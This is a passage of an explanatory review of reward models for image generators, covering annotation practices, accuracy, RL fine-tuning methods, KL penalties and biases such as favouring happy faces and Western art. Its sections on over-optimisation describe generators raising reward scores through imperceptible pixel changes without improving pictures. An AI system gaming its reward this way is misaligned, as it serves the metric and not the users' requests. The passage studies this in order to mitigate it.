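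The gap also measures how widely people agree, which may differ from how much better one picture is. If 95% of raters notice a faint colour cast and choose the picture without it, the gap is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Two portraits that divide raters 70 to 30 have a gap less than a third as large, even if the raters care far more about the portraits. Reinforcement learning treats the gap as the size of an improvement, so the generator gets a larger reward for removing the colour cast than for producing the preferred portrait.

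A generator keeps producing new pictures, so developers can't fit a separate score for each one. They train a network to compute the score from the prompt and the image. Preference models describe their training losses in different terms, but Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, show that for a pair with a clear winner the common versions all reduce to

log(1 + exp(s(rejected) − s(chosen))).

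If a developer records only the majority vote for A, a 70/30 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. This loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, instead of reaching its minimum at 0.85.

The same formula can be used for media other than pictures. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the method from language models, where developers had already trained reward models on people's rankings of written answers. To score fiction or music, a developer can collect choices between two stories or two songs made for the same prompt and train a network that accepts text or sound. These judgements take much longer to collect than judgements of images. In two examples from Ma and colleagues, annotators needed on average about ten and six seconds to compare two images, too little time to read two stories or listen to two songs.

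### What the annotators were asked

Xu and colleagues built ImageReward from prompts that real users had written. They took four to nine generated images for each prompt and hired annotators to rate them and then rank them from best to worst. A full ranking of nine images yields 36 pairs, and the dataset has 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. The scoring network starts from BLIP, a network that relates images to text. It takes both the prompt and the image as input, so a beautiful picture of a beach can score badly if the prompt was "a photo of a doctor".

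The annotators had to consider three criteria. Alignment meant that the image matched the prompt. Fidelity covered correctness and looks. A unicorn should have one horn, for example, and the top mark went to images that were error-free and beautiful. Harmlessness ruled out, among other things, pornography, violence and images that denigrate particular groups. When the criteria conflicted, annotators were usually supposed to put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of alignment, but they could make exceptions and were expected to use their judgement.

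ImageReward's single score therefore combines an ethical requirement with an aesthetic one, and no one explicitly chose how much weight each should get. The data may also contain very little about demeaning portrayals. Annotators could mark an image as defaming a protected group, but Xu and colleagues report finding no such images.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the pictures. Users of a web application typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The paper used 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users to train PickScore. In PickScore, one network turns the prompt into a list of numbers and another does the same for the image. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and scales the total to get the image's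 score. For a tie, training aims at a probability of one half for each image, which pulls their scores together.

Pick-a-Pic also keeps an anonymous identifier for each user, so researchers can see which users disagreed, although PickScore itself does not vary its scores by user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to train personalised rewards. It selects the 631 users with the most comparisons and sets aside 50 comparisons from each to test whether the reward predicts choices it was not fitted to.

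The first Human Preference Score (HPS), from 2023, was a version of CLIP adjusted using about 25,000 choices. HPSv2 used 798,000. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and had it output a score instead of words. They also added real photographs, because earlier datasets contained few pictures better than the generators of the time could make. They found that LAION's aesthetic predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained their own to choose the photographs, and kept the highest-scoring images in each category before annotators compared any of them.

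The instructions for these datasets differ considerably. The HPSv2 wording in the table comes from *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), which compares several of the instructions.

| Score | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | Competition voters and AI enthusiasts | How good the image was, from 1 to 10 |
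| ImageReward | Hired annotators | Match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| PickScore | The people who wrote the prompts | Which image they personally preferred |
| HPSv2 | Hired annotators | Personal aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality |
| HPSv3 | Annotators who had passed a test | Which image they preferred, considering detail, artistry, aesthetics and match to the prompt |

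Mannering and colleagues tested whether such differences in wording matter. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Two of the four faces were actually real photographs, and the analysis compared only those two so that differences in technical quality would not explain the result. Under both instructions, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, and this tendency was stronger among those ranking by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028).

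The effect of the wording needs replication because there were so few participants. If it replicates, asking about quality would reduce the influence of a sitter's looks on the data but not remove it. A developer using a dataset labelled "quality" could still be training a generator partly on how attractive annotators found the people in the pictures.

### Choosing the raters and the pairs

To screen annotators for HPSv3, Ma and colleagues used 600 image pairs that twenty professional artists had judged with 80% agreement. Each applicant saw 20 of these pairs at random and had to give the expected answer on at least 16. Between 9 and 19 successful applicants then judged each pair in the main dataset, and their answers determined whether it passed the 95% confidence filter, though the paper also mentions a 90% threshold. Confidence differs from the share of votes. In one of the paper's examples,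 eight of nine annotators agreed and the confidence was 0.98.

The paper treats agreement among annotators as a sign of good data and reports that it averaged 76.5% in the new dataset, up from 59.9% in HPSv2's. That makes sense if the dissenters were careless, but not if their tastes differ. A pair that splits annotators 70 to 30 would probably fail the filter, yet the split is useful because it trains the model to give the two pictures similar scores. Without such pairs, the model's scores for divisive pictures are based on pictures on which nearly everyone agreed.

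Guo and colleagues criticise the filter on these grounds, but they write as though it covered all of HPSv3's training data. Ma and colleagues' breakdown shows that it didn't. Of about 1.52 million training pairs, 652,000 came from the new annotations and passed the filter. A network trained on hand-picked good examples selected another 250,000 from HPSv2's dataset. The remaining 620,000, about two-fifths of the total, were choices from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's dataset and users of the image generator Midjourney, and did not go through the agreement filter. HPSv3 therefore learned from some divisive pictures, although the pooled data still produce one score for everybody.

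The entry test may matter as much as the filter, because it removes people as well as pairs. An applicant with consistent but unusual taste could fail it for the same reason as a careless one. The successful applicants were also fairly young, with 89% aged 18 to 40. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage and say the group captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". Those preferences are a reasonable target for some products, but they are narrower than the general human preference that the score is named after.

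HPSv3 allows for uncertainty by outputting a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single score for each image. It predicts the probability that one image is preferred to another by averaging over both curves. Wide curves move this probability towards one half, so a mistaken label does less damage in training. This raised accuracy on the paper's own test set only from 76.3% to 76.9%, and on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%. A bell curve also can't describe opinions of a picture that half the raters love and half dislike, because it has one peak and those opinions would form two.

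### Scoring the parts separately

A single overall choice does not show what the annotator was responding to, so some developers ask about several qualities separately. MPS, a preference model from 2024, learns from 918,000 choices and covers several dimensions of preference. VisionReward, as Guo and colleagues describe it, has labels for individual qualities such as lighting, colour and detail, and uses linear regression to combine them into an overall score. The result is a weighted sum:

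s = w₁ × lighting + w₂ × colour + w₃ × detail + …

A developer can see how the weights in such a score affect the ranking. Suppose the sombre portrait of a doctor gets 2 for lighting and 9 for detail, while the cheerful one gets 7 and 6. With weights of 0.7 for lighting and 0.3 for detail, the sombre portrait scores 4.1 and the cheerful one 6.7. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they score 7.6 and 6.2. The order depends on how much lighting counts, which a single score from PickScore would not reveal.

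But someone still has to choose the weights or fit them to people's overall preferences, and a linear formula applies the same weights to every prompt. Poor light then lowers the score as much for a picture about exhaustion as for a holiday advertisement. Guo and colleagues argue that VisionReward puts too much emphasis on brightness, positive mood and prominent subjects. Under Chang's argument about parity, separate scores also avoid a forced ranking, but adding them together brings it back.

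### Judges that give reasons

Developers can also ask a vision-language model which of two pictures is better and why. This needs no training on preference data. Jiang and Chen (2025) tested the idea on generated art in *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot*. Experts compared two pictures at a time, always with the same content and style, because the researchers think works as different as the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica* are much harder to compare objectively. Jiang and Chen left out pairs on which the experts were evenly divided.

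The researchers converted the experts' choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, did the same for each automatic judge, and measured how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlations below compare rankings of the pictures within each task.

| Judge | Direct answer | General step-by-step reasoning | ArtCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
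| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Telling the models to reason step by step did not help any of them. Jiang and Chen found that the models tended to produce opinions and interpretations that the picture did not support. In their alternative, ArtCoT, the model first describes the content, the style and the two pictures in detail, then acts as an art critic and uses that description to choose between the pictures. ArtCoT's gain seems to come from making the model gather evidence before it decides, since two models with built-in reasoning scored only 0.18 and 0.25.

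On the same test, the LAION predictor reached 0.40, HPSv2 0.29 and PickScore 0.20. The LAION predictor is older and ignores the prompt, yet it did better than both preference models, so a score that predicts ordinary users' choices may not predict experts' judgements of art. All these results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and newer judges may do better. The test also left out evenly divided pairs, which made it easier.

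The explanations help a person check a verdict, though a fluent explanation may not reflect what produced it. A verdict that A is better than B is still a comparison, so a developer has to fit something like the Bradley–Terry model to get a score from many such verdicts. Jiang and Chen also used Elo ratings, familiar from chess, which apply the same formula on a different scale. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of about 147 Elo points.

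### How well the scores predict people's choices

The standard test of a preference model is how often it gives the higher score to the image people chose, on pairs it did not train on. Ma and colleagues compared scorers on four test sets, with results given as percentages.

| Scorer | HPSv3's test set | HPSv2's test set | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
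| LAION predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

Random guessing would get about half the pairs right on most of these tests. It scores 56.8% on Pick-a-Pic because Kirstain and colleagues give half a point when either the prediction or the user's answer is a tie. The LAION predictor does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic.

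The choice of test set affects the accuracy figures at least as much as the choice of scorer. Every scorer in the table does best on HPSv2's test set, where even the LAION predictor gets 77%. That dataset includes pictures from old and weak generators, so many of its pairs may be easy to judge. A claim that a reward model is "85% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs it was tested on.

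People's disagreement limits how accurate a single score can be. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair in a test, a scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would match only 70% of individual choices. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and two researchers on 71.2%. So the best scorer's 67.5% on that test set may be close to the highest accuracy possible without information about who is choosing.

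PickScore seems to predict a stranger's choice about as well as another person does. It predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts. Kirstain and colleagues describe this result as superhuman, but the test had only 500 examples, so a difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance. The experts were also the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what the users had in mind when writing their prompts.

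Disagreement among annotators explains less of the error on HPSv3's test set. HPSv3 picks the wrong image in 23% of the pairs, and the other scorers do so in at least 34%. Ma and colleagues say the decisions in their dataset met a 90% agreement threshold. If that holds for the test pairs, a good scorer should get nearly all of them right, and differences in taste can't account for most of the mistakes.

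An imperfect score can still help choose among many images. Kirstain and colleagues generated several pictures for each prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred these picks to the generator's ordinary output 71% of the time, and to the LAION predictor's picks 85% of the time.

Scores also look much more accurate when researchers use them to rank whole generators, because averaging over thousands of images cancels many individual errors. Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between HPSv3's ranking of generators and people's ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.76 for an aesthetic predictor. However, reinforcement learning usually uses each image's score separately, so accuracy on single pairs is more relevant to a developer who wants to use the score as a reward.

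## What happens when a generator is trained to raise an aesthetic score?

In 2023, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to raise the LAION aesthetic score on prompts that each named one of 45 common animals. The generator went from making pictures that looked like photographs to making artistic drawings, although no prompt asked for a drawing. The LAION predictor was trained on people's ratings of images, and the highest-rated images were mostly artwork, so drawings were probably an easy way to score well.

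Training can change a generator's style even when the reward does not measure style. In another experiment by Black and colleagues, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched a prompt such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The pictures came to match their prompts much better, but nearly all also became more cartoon-like or artistic. The researchers suggest that the original training data showed animals doing such things mainly in cartoons, or that the vision-language model recognised simple pictures more easily. The effects of training also carried over to animals and everyday objects not in the training prompts.

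### Rewarding a series of small steps

Black and colleagues' method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), treats the removal of noise as a series of decisions. At each step the network estimates a slightly cleaner picture and the sampling procedure adds a little randomness, so the next picture is a draw from a bell curve around the estimate. The probability of each draw has a short formula, whereas the probability that the generator makes a particular finished picture is impractical to compute.

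One round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator makes a batch of pictures, and the program records every intermediate picture.
2. The reward model scores the finished pictures. The intermediate ones get no score.
3. For each recorded step, calculus shows how to adjust the network's settings to make that step more probable.
4. Training multiplies each adjustment by the score of the finished picture, adds the results together and changes the network accordingly.

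The next round starts with new pictures from the changed network. In symbols, each picture x₀ for a prompt c contributes

r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

where r is the reward and ∇ stands for the direction of adjustment.

Every step in generating a picture gets the same credit, even if an early step settled the composition and the later ones only sharpened the picture. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls this a severe problem for visual rewards, which are often available only once the picture is finished.

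### Comparing pictures made for the same prompt

A raw score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. If beaches generally score higher than doctors, a dull beach may get a higher reward than the best portrait of a doctor. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models, compares each output only with others made for the same prompt. The generator makes a group of pictures, and each one gets an advantage:

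A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four pictures of a doctor score 5, 6, 6 and 7. The scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the pictures' advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the steps that produced the last picture more probable and those that produced the first less probable.

This suits preference scores, because the advantages also depend only on the gaps between scores. The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that a difference no rater would notice can push the generator as hard as a difference of a full point. For example, scores of 5.99, 6, 6 and 6.01 produce the same advantages as before.

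*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to flow-matching models, which include many recent image generators. These models normally turn a given patch of starting noise into exactly one picture, so there are no random steps for training to make more or less probable. *Flow-GRPO* added randomness to each step without changing the overall distribution of pictures at any stage. It also generated the training pictures in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which sped up training more than fourfold without lowering the final reward.

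*DanceGRPO* (2025) makes a similar adaptation for both diffusion and flow-matching models, and reports improvements of up to 181% over earlier methods on image and video benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks, such as HPSv2.1, are reward models, so a large gain on them doesn't show that the pictures improved as much.

Newer methods still compare outputs within groups but change how the generator learns from the comparison. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffusionNFT, which turns each advantage into a weight in an ordinary training loss. This avoids working through the whole recorded series of steps, and the paper cites reports that DiffusionNFT is 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

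### Following the slope of the score

GRPO uses only one number from each picture, its score. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, uses the score's gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the score. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, also uses the gradient.

Passing the slope back through every step takes a lot of computation, so both methods have shortcuts. DRaFT can pass it back through just the last few steps, and *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a handbook, reports that using only one step makes training substantially more efficient. ReFL stops before the picture is finished, estimates the final result directly and scores the estimate.

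According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT, which trains a generator using the gradient of the reward, reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning in experiments on Stable Diffusion. But following the gradient to a higher score may not improve the picture. Clark and colleagues also used reward gradients to make adversarial pictures from prompts such as "bear" and "dog", optimising them so that an image classifier would label them "cat".

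### What the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty limits how far training can move the generator in pursuit of reward. Let p₀ be the original generator's distribution of images y for a prompt x, and p the trained generator's. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀),

where E is the average over the trained generator's images and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution has an exact formula:

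p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r = β(log p* − log p₀ + log Z). Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the terms in p₀ and leaves

β log Z(x) − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term doesn't depend on the trained generator. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best choice.

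Under the formula, optimal training multiplies each image's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the image's reward. Suppose the original generator makes only two pictures, A and B, and 70% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), so optimal training multiplies the odds of getting A by (7/3) to the power 1/β.

| β | A's final share if it starts at 50% | A's final share if it starts at 10% |
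|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

With equal starting shares and β at 1, picture A gets 70% of outputs, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.1, picture B appears about once in 4,800 outputs, although 30% of raters prefer it. The original generator also has little influence under this weaker penalty, since A ends up with more than 99% of outputs even if it started at 10%.

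Variety disappears in this example even though the reward model matches people's votes exactly, because training raises the average score. Without any penalty, the generator gets the highest average by making only the top-scoring picture, however small its lead. The pictures that disappear may differ in style, mood or the people they show.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The way developers collect votes also affects the outputs. If they record only the majority's choice and the fitted gap in scores grows to 3, picture A gets 95% of outputs even with β at 1.

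Real training only approximates this optimum. Black and colleagues tried to follow the formula more literally by repeatedly retraining the generator on its own pictures, with more weight on those with higher rewards. One of their weighting schemes was exponential, as in the formula. DDPO achieved higher rewards than this method on all three tasks they compared, which were to produce small files, large files and pictures of high aesthetic quality.

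### Losing quality and losing variety

Liu and colleagues measured the penalty's effect by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without it, using three rewards. The first checks the number, colour and position of objects, as in "a photo of four giraffes". The second checks the spelling of words in the picture, and the third is PickScore. The original generator scored 63% on the first task, 59% on the second and 21.72 on PickScore. On a separate set of varied prompts, an automatic scorer gave its images 4.07 for general quality.

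| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Result on the trained task | General image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | No | 95% | 2.77 |
| Objects | Yes | 95% | 4.01 |
| Spelling | No | 93% | 3.66 |
| Spelling | Yes | 92% | 4.06 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 |

Training on objects without the penalty produced a clear case of over-optimisation, in which a reward keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. The generator put the right number of objects in the right places, but the pictures got worse. With the penalty, it reached the same 95% and lost almost no quality. Liu and colleagues found that adding the penalty differs from stopping the unpenalised training early, since the penalised training took longer but reached an equally high reward.

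With PickScore, quality rose slightly with or without the penalty. Without it, however, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The scores in the table rate images one at a time, so they could not reveal this. Liu and colleagues noticed it by looking at several pictures together. They also suspect that the quality measures overlap with PickScore, which would make those measures poor at detecting faults that PickScore misses.

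The penalty prevented this collapse, although Liu and colleagues still saw occasional over-optimisation on certain prompts.

### Scores that rise with invisible changes

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation for some over-optimisation and a way to reduce it. They start from adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which pixel changes invisible to people cause the classifier to mislabel the image. A reward model is a similar kind of network, so tiny changes may raise its score without improving the picture. A generator trained by following the slope of the score could learn to make such changes.

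They measure this weakness as sharpness, which is the largest drop in score that a very small change to the picture can cause:

sharpness = r(y) − the lowest r(y + ε), for all changes ε smaller than a limit ρ.

Suppose two pictures both score 30, but the tiny change that lowers each score the most takes one to 29.9 and the other to 22. The second score is much sharper, which means it depends on details too small to matter to a viewer.

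Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT to raise its HPSv2 score, and tracked sharpness throughout. As sharpness rose, scores from two other preference models tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since anything else that grew during training would show a similar correlation.

Kim and Sim's remedy provides better evidence. Training raises the score of the lowest-scoring version of a picture within a small distance, rather than the score of the picture itself. The generator then gains little from a score that drops sharply when a few pixels change. They apply the same idea to the generator's weights, so that a score must also stay high when the weights change slightly. Neither step requires retraining the reward model.

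On one set of prompts, ordinary DRaFT training raised the HPSv2.1 score from 24.02 to 25.59 but lowered PickScore from 21.02 to 20.96, a mild case of over-optimisation. With the remedy, the scores rose to 26.67 and 21.12. The gain was much larger for AlignProp, a related method. On another set of prompts, its HPSv2.1 score rose from 24.93 to 32.02 and its ImageReward score from 0.03 to 0.53. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, adding the remedy to ReFL raised HPSv2.1 only from 31.22 to 31.43.

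These numbers need some caution. Kim and Sim judged success mainly with other reward models, and their study of human preferences had only 17 participants, which they accept is too few to be conclusive. Some of their tables are also inconsistent. One gives an ImageReward score of 1.452 for a method with the remedy, while another gives 0.903 for what appears to be the same result.

Even if the remedy works as well as reported, it addresses only scores that depend on tiny changes to an image. Suppose a reward model scores every smiling face higher than every sad one. Altering a few pixels won't reverse that preference, so training on the lowest-scoring nearby version of each image will still favour smiles. Other defences that Kim and Sim describe, such as allowing for uncertainty in the reward model or adding a reward for diversity, may help more with such errors.

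### Prompts for pictures that most people dislike

Guo and colleagues tested generators as well as reward models on their 300 altered captions, to see whether aesthetic training leads generators to ignore unusual requests. The original captions came from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, the researchers picked two to four of twelve qualities, including clarity, brightness, realism and emotion. A vision-language model then rewrote the caption to include whatever VisionReward's annotation guidelines describe as bad for those qualities.

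Each of ten generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered caption. Guo and colleagues used HPSv3 to score both pictures against the original caption, so a larger drop and a lower final score in the table are signs that the generator produced the unattractive effects requested in the altered caption.

| Generator | How it differs from others in its family | Drop in HPSv3 | Score for the altered caption |
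|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Probably has some aesthetic training already | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | Further trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Further trained to follow complex prompts | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Flux Krea | Trained from a rawer version to one team's taste | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Base version | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | Strong aesthetic training | 4.2 | 7.1 |
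| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base version | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| The same, with GenEval | Trained to get objects right | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| The same, with PickScore | Trained to raise PickScore | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Google's closed model | 9.4 | 2.7 |

A separate vision-language judge compared DanceFlux's two pictures for each caption. About 64% of the time, the picture made from the altered caption fitted that caption no better than the ordinary picture did. The base version of Flux followed the altered captions more often, so the difficulty of the prompts can't explain all of DanceFlux's failures.

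The effect was weaker in other models. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore made its pictures more polished, but the judge's comparisons showed no significant fall in how often it followed the altered caption (p = 0.57). Flux Krea, which its developers trained to their own taste partly to avoid a typical "AI" look, followed altered captions better than the other Flux models. Training to a narrower taste may have helped, but Flux Krea also started from a different version of the generator.

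Among the reward models, HPSv3's 38% was the lowest accuracy at picking the picture that fitted the altered caption, and the others varied widely.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L, without preference training | 97% |
| CLIP-L, without preference training | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| HPS (first version) | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 are based on CLIP, and ImageReward is based on BLIP. All four did worse than the corresponding scorer without preference training, which suggests that learning people's general preferences made them worse at recognising an unusual request. HPSv3, which had the most striking result, is built on a different kind of network, so its comparison with CLIP and BLIP is less direct. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5, a large general-purpose model, which got 85%. PickScore learned from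 people choosing pictures for their own prompts, which may have made it more sensitive to what a prompt asks for.

### Sad faces, blurred photographs and real paintings

To isolate one quality, Guo and colleagues made pictures of happy people and used Nano Banana to make the people look angry, fearful or sad. They tried to leave everything else the same. They then gave each scorer a prompt describing the negative emotion and tested whether it scored the matching picture higher.

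| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 usually preferred the happy face, even though the prompt asked for another emotion. Generators trained on such scores can acquire the same bias. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts and inserted each of four emotions in turn. They used BLIP to rate how clearly the face in each picture showed the requested emotion. Flux Dev got about the same rating for all four, between 0.48 and 0.51. DanceFlux got 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness. If a user asks DanceFlux for a doctor grieving after a patient's death, the doctor might well look calm or even pleased.

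The bias also appears with real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs in which effects such as blur, grain or extreme exposure appeared to be deliberate. They had a generator make a clean picture of the same content for each one, then scored both against a prompt that asked for the effect. HPSv3 rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. Guo and colleagues suggest that part of that gap may arise because HPSv3 gives higher scores to pictures that look generated, rather than because it penalises blur.

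Real paintings had an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, whereas generated pictures that the model favours typically score between 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues checked whether the paintings were too hard for a network to interpret. BLIP matched them to their captions with a near-perfect score of 0.996, which fell to 0.086 when the researchers shuffled the captions, so the paintings were unlikely to have been too hard to interpret. Their place near the bottom of the leaderboard is weaker evidence, because the generators on it were given different prompts.

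### Is it reasonable to please most people?

A developer could defend these results by arguing that the effects Guo and colleagues asked for are technical flaws, which a good generator should avoid. The developer could also argue that the effects are legitimate but rare, and that pleasing the majority is a practical default for a product with many users.

Guo and colleagues answer that emotion, brightness and realism are artistic choices, and that only lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, though even blur is often deliberate. They reply to the second defence that a system shouldn't sacrifice people with unusual needs to please everyone else. Many people use image generators because they offer nearly unlimited control without requiring professional skills. Replacing a gloomy picture with a cheerful one removes that control and implies that the user's taste was wrong.

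The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably favour general preferences by default. If a user types only "a photo of a doctor", the generator has to choose some lighting, and light that most people like is a sensible choice. But if the user has asked for harsh light, other users' preferences do not justify overriding that request.

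Generators also seem able to follow unusual requests without making worse ordinary pictures. Guo and colleagues report that Nano Banana and GPT-Image, OpenAI's image generator, do well at both. But these models are closed, so other developers can't tell which training method would achieve the same result. The study also doesn't measure how often users make unusual requests, which affects how much a developer should spend on them.

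The majority defence has a limit even when the prompt leaves the choice open. If 70% of people prefer one picture, that justifies producing it more often than the alternative, but not producing the alternative only once in 4,800 attempts, particularly when a generator can return several pictures at once and let the user choose.

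## What does an aesthetic reward do to the people depicted?

An aesthetic reward can change which people appear in generated pictures and how they look, even though the developer asked only for better-looking pictures. Researchers have found such effects at several stages, from the choice of training data to fine-tuning. Some of their results seem to conflict only because the studies measured different things.

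### Which pictures pass an aesthetic filter

Taylor and colleagues audited the LAION predictor as a filter. They started with about 1.2 billion captioned images that it had scored at 4.5 or higher. About 625,000 of these scored at least 6.5, and researchers often use that smaller set for fine-tuning. For each of a list of words describing social groups, they computed the pointwise mutual information:

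PMI = log [P(word and score ≥ 6.5) / (P(word) × P(score ≥ 6.5))].

P is the share of images for which the condition holds. The PMI is zero if the word occurs with high-scoring images as often as chance would predict, and positive if it occurs more often.

"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the terms. Images whose captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely to pass the filter than chance would predict. Among the images that passed, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 102 used "gay" or "gays", 9 used "transgender" and none used "non-binary".

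The audit's main strength is that its figures describe a real dataset that developers use. But the figures count words in captions rather than the people pictured. Captions that mention "Asian" or "African" people passed more often than those that mention "Caucasian" or "European" people, and Taylor and colleagues point out that captions may leave whiteness unmentioned. The word "women" may also accompany posed portraits more often than the word "men", in which case the predictor could be responding to the pose. The skew may also be different at a threshold of 5, which the first Stable Diffusion used.

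Passing the filter more often is not clearly good for women either. Taylor and colleagues connect the result to the "male gaze", a term for art that presents women for the pleasure of a male viewer, and warn that more pictures of women in training data could worsen the problem of sexual images made without consent. Their data give only mixed support for the link to the male gaze. When they scored 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, the median was 5.90 for portraits and 5.45 for nude paintings, and only 3 of 1,923 nudes reached 6.5. A predictor that simply favoured sexualised women should have scored the nudes higher than the portraits, although paintings may be a poor guide to how it treats photographs.

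The predictor also favours art from some cultures over others. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored 6.5 or higher. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, while 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a Western taste that extends to those prints.

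Much of the gap probably exists because the predictor scores flat pictures higher than objects. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Greek and Roman art, which is part of the Western canon, came last at 4.29. On WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 1 of 762 by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. Still, a filter that favours realistic flat pictures removes most of the art of many cultures, whether or not the gap reflects anyone's taste in those cultures' art.

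AI enthusiasts supplied one set of the ratings used to train the predictor, and the documentation for that set warns that most of these raters probably lived in the United States and Europe. This fits the audit's results, but showing that the raters caused those results would require retraining the predictor on other people's ratings.

### Raising a score by changing the noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues studied what happens when a system actively raises a score. They used ReNO, a method for generators that turn a prompt and a patch of random noise into a picture in a single step. It works as follows:

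1. The generator G makes a picture from the prompt p and the noise ε.
2. The reward model R scores the picture.
3. Calculus shows how to change the noise so that the score rises.
4. The program changes the noise slightly and starts again, 100 times in all.

Each round replaces ε with

ε + η × ∇[K(ε) + λ × R(G(ε, p), p)],

where η sets the size of the change, K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and λ is the weight on the reward. The network and the prompt stay the same throughout, so any difference between the first picture and the last comes from the change in the noise.

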